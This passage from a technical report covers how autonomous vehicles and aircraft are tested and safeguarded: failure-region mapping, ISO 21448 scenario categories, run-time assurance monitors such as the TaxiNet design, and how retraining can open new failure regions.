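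Defining coverage by understanding has an advantage over counting tests, since the nine evenly placed tests of the toy square did not show what happens at the hole. But the definition does not give a number, so two teams could disagree about whether a given space had been covered.

The autonomy guidebook recommends *automated outlier search and boundary testing*, and lists RAPT among the tools for it. Outlier search looks for unusual results, such as those many standard deviations from the mean, while boundary search looks for places where the output changes quickly. Testers can then concentrate live tests in those areas. The department notes that the method needs sufficiently representative models and simulations, and that connecting them to statistical tools costs extra, but it doesn't say how much.

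An outlier search can examine only existing runs. A boundary search can still miss a small failure region, and it needs many more tests as parameters are added.

A new edition of the AI guidebook may be on the way. Jordan and Sparrow (2025), in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, invited readers to help with version 2. As of June 2026, the *Policies and Guides Change Log* of DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, showed no revision. But the log does not list the autonomy guidebook at all, so it could also be missing a revision of the AI guidebook.

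### Known and unknown hazards on the road

ISO 21448, an international standard for carmakers published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken. Its subject is called the *safety of the intended functionality*, or SOTIF. For example, a camera might meet its specification and still miss a pedestrian against a low sun. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse. A separate standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a failed chip.

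ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four groups:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | The developers have shown that the car copes | The car would cope, but nobody has shown it |
| Hazardous | The developers know that the car may cause harm | The car may cause harm, and nobody knows |

Developers try to shrink both hazardous groups until the remaining risk is acceptable. That risk depends on how often each scenario occurs and how much harm it could do.

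Before anyone tests the toy car, all of its scenarios are unknown, including the hazardous ones in the hole. A test that lands in the hole makes one hazardous scenario known, and tracing the hole's boundary makes the rest of the disc known. The developers can then improve the car and retest it, which may move the disc into the known safe group, or they can forbid automated driving in those conditions. Waymo imposed such a restriction when it paused freeway rides after its cars entered construction zones, though the pause was much broader than a precise map would have required.

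Calling a scenario "known" is risky when the label comes from a surrogate model. Tu and colleagues' model, for example, labelled some failures as passes. A developer who classified every predicted pass as "known, not hazardous" would have put those failures in the one group that nobody is still searching. It would be safer to record whether each label came from a test, a proof or a prediction.

### Restricting a system to its safe regions

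Once a system is in use, a map can help decide when to let it act. In *run-time assurance*, a monitor continuously checks the situation and switches to a simpler, more dependable controller when the learned one may be unreliable. This allows the learned system to operate most of the time even if it is unreliable in some situations.

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) described such a design for an aircraft that steers along a runway by camera, as TaxiNet does. Separate monitors estimated the aircraft's position from GPS, inertial sensors and conventional image processing. Based on that position and where the aircraft would come to a stop, the system let it continue, slowed it down or halted it. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to recover, which helped avoid unnecessary stops on the runway, themselves a hazard.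 To test the design, the engineers deliberately used a network trained only on morning images and ran it at 4 pm. The monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe, but the presentation gives only individual demonstrations, not a success rate.

Those monitors worked without a performance map, because they checked the aircraft's position directly. A map would allow an earlier response. An operator who knew that TaxiNet failed at the runway crossing could have disengaged the network before the aircraft got there, instead of waiting for the aircraft to drift.

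A monitor can use a map this way only if it can identify which region the system is in, and some of the map's parameters may be impossible to measure in time. In the Apollo tests, for example, nobody could know how long the pedestrian would hesitate until she started walking again.

Other parameters can be measured, but with some uncertainty, so the monitor needs a margin. Suppose measurement error and handover time together require a margin of 0.05 around the toy hole, or 2.5 km/h or 2.5° of sun height. The excluded disc then has a radius of 0.1 and covers 3.1% of the square, four times the area of the hole itself. That is probably tolerable. But if the same failure area were scattered over a hundred discs of radius 0.005, the same margin would exclude about 60% of the square. Even a perfect map could therefore be nearly useless to a monitor if the failures are very scattered.

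False alarms add unnecessary handovers. If all scenarios are equally likely and the monitor detects 99% of those in the single hole but raises an alarm in 1% of the safe ones, more than half of its handovers are unnecessary.

A monitor could instead look for signs that the network can't handle the current situation. The AI guidebook suggests checking whether the current input or state was rare in training, whether the output is outside the usual range, and whether a tiny change in the input would change the output. These checks should catch unfamiliar conditions, such as snow for a system trained in the desert, but they may miss a small hole surrounded by familiar conditions, where both the input and the output can look normal.

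Cofer raised a more basic doubt about whether engineers can build a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. A monitor for speed and time of day is simple, but one that must recognise an unusual arrangement of traffic cones may need its own neural network, which would have its own failure regions. According to the autonomy guidebook, it is also a significant challenge to define a safety boundary with many dimensions and check it in real time. Testers must also show that the handover is fast enough and that the backup can cope with the situations in which it takes over.

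Porter and colleagues proposed widening a system's permissions gradually, as hospitals do with newly qualified doctors. The military would first approve only the least risky capability, and only under supervision. During real missions, the system would also record what it would have done with riskier capabilities. Those records could extend the map at little risk, although they cannot show how other people or vehicles would have reacted to actions the system never took.

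### What survives retraining

A performance map belongs to one version of a system. The same weights affect a network's output in many different scenarios, so correcting a mistake in one place can change the output elsewhere. If a small training step changes the output at scenario x by Δ, it changes the output at another scenario x′ by approximately

Δ × [g(x) · g(x′)] / [g(x) · g(x)]

Here g(x) is the list of slopes of the output at x with respect to each weight, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If a step corrects the estimated position at a runway crossing by 2 m, and the ratio for another stretch of runway is 0.4, the estimate there moves by 0.8 m. If the aircraft had only 0.5 m to spare on that stretch, the correction has opened a new hole.

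Developers can include old examples in the new training set, but this protects the output only at and around those examples. TaxiNet's overall success rate dropped after further training on the crossing alone, which shows that training on one region can harm performance in others. The drop does not show where the new failures were or what shape they had.

After a component is retrained, the choice of parameters, the simulator and any monitor that checks the vehicle's physical position can usually stay the same. Old failures are easy to reuse as *regression tests*, which check whether a known problem has gone or come back. A map that does not depend on the retrained component, such as Sharifi and colleagues' map of dangerous detection errors, may also remain valid.

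Scenarios that passed earlier need to be retested. If a tester reruns 300 of them, chosen at random, and all pass, she can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the scenarios that used to pass now fail. The 300 tests would still miss a new hole covering 0.1% of those scenarios about 74% of the time.

A search for failures can also build on earlier searches. Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, trained an adversary to cause failures in a series of related systems. Each search produces an estimate of how useful each disturbance is for causing a failure. The next search combines the earlier estimates with one it learns from scratch, and learns how much weight to give each estimate in different situations.

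This halved the number of training steps in some cases for successive versions of an agent learning to cross a grid. It sometimes cut them by more than a factor of ten for a simulated car approaching a pedestrian. The simpler option of adjusting the last layer of the previous search gave a good start but usually ended with worse results than starting again. The basic method could also be slower than starting again when the systems failed in very different ways. Corso and Kochenderfer mostly solved this by having the search learn to translate old estimates to the new system.

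The car results give little evidence about new holes. The car followed hand-written rules, and the researchers simulated progress by narrowing an artificial blind spot from 30° to 6° without changing its direction. Each new blind spot therefore lay inside the old one, where earlier searches had already found failures. The savings are for finding likely failures, which is easier than mapping all of them.

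A system that keeps learning in use becomes a new version without anyone deciding to retrain it, so test results apply only to the version that was tested. The autonomy guidebook gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, which could affect how it drives over any brown ground. A fixed network can also get worse as its surroundings change, and the AI guidebook advises operators to compare recent inputs with the training and test data. This may require building in recording equipment that the vehicle does not need for its missions.
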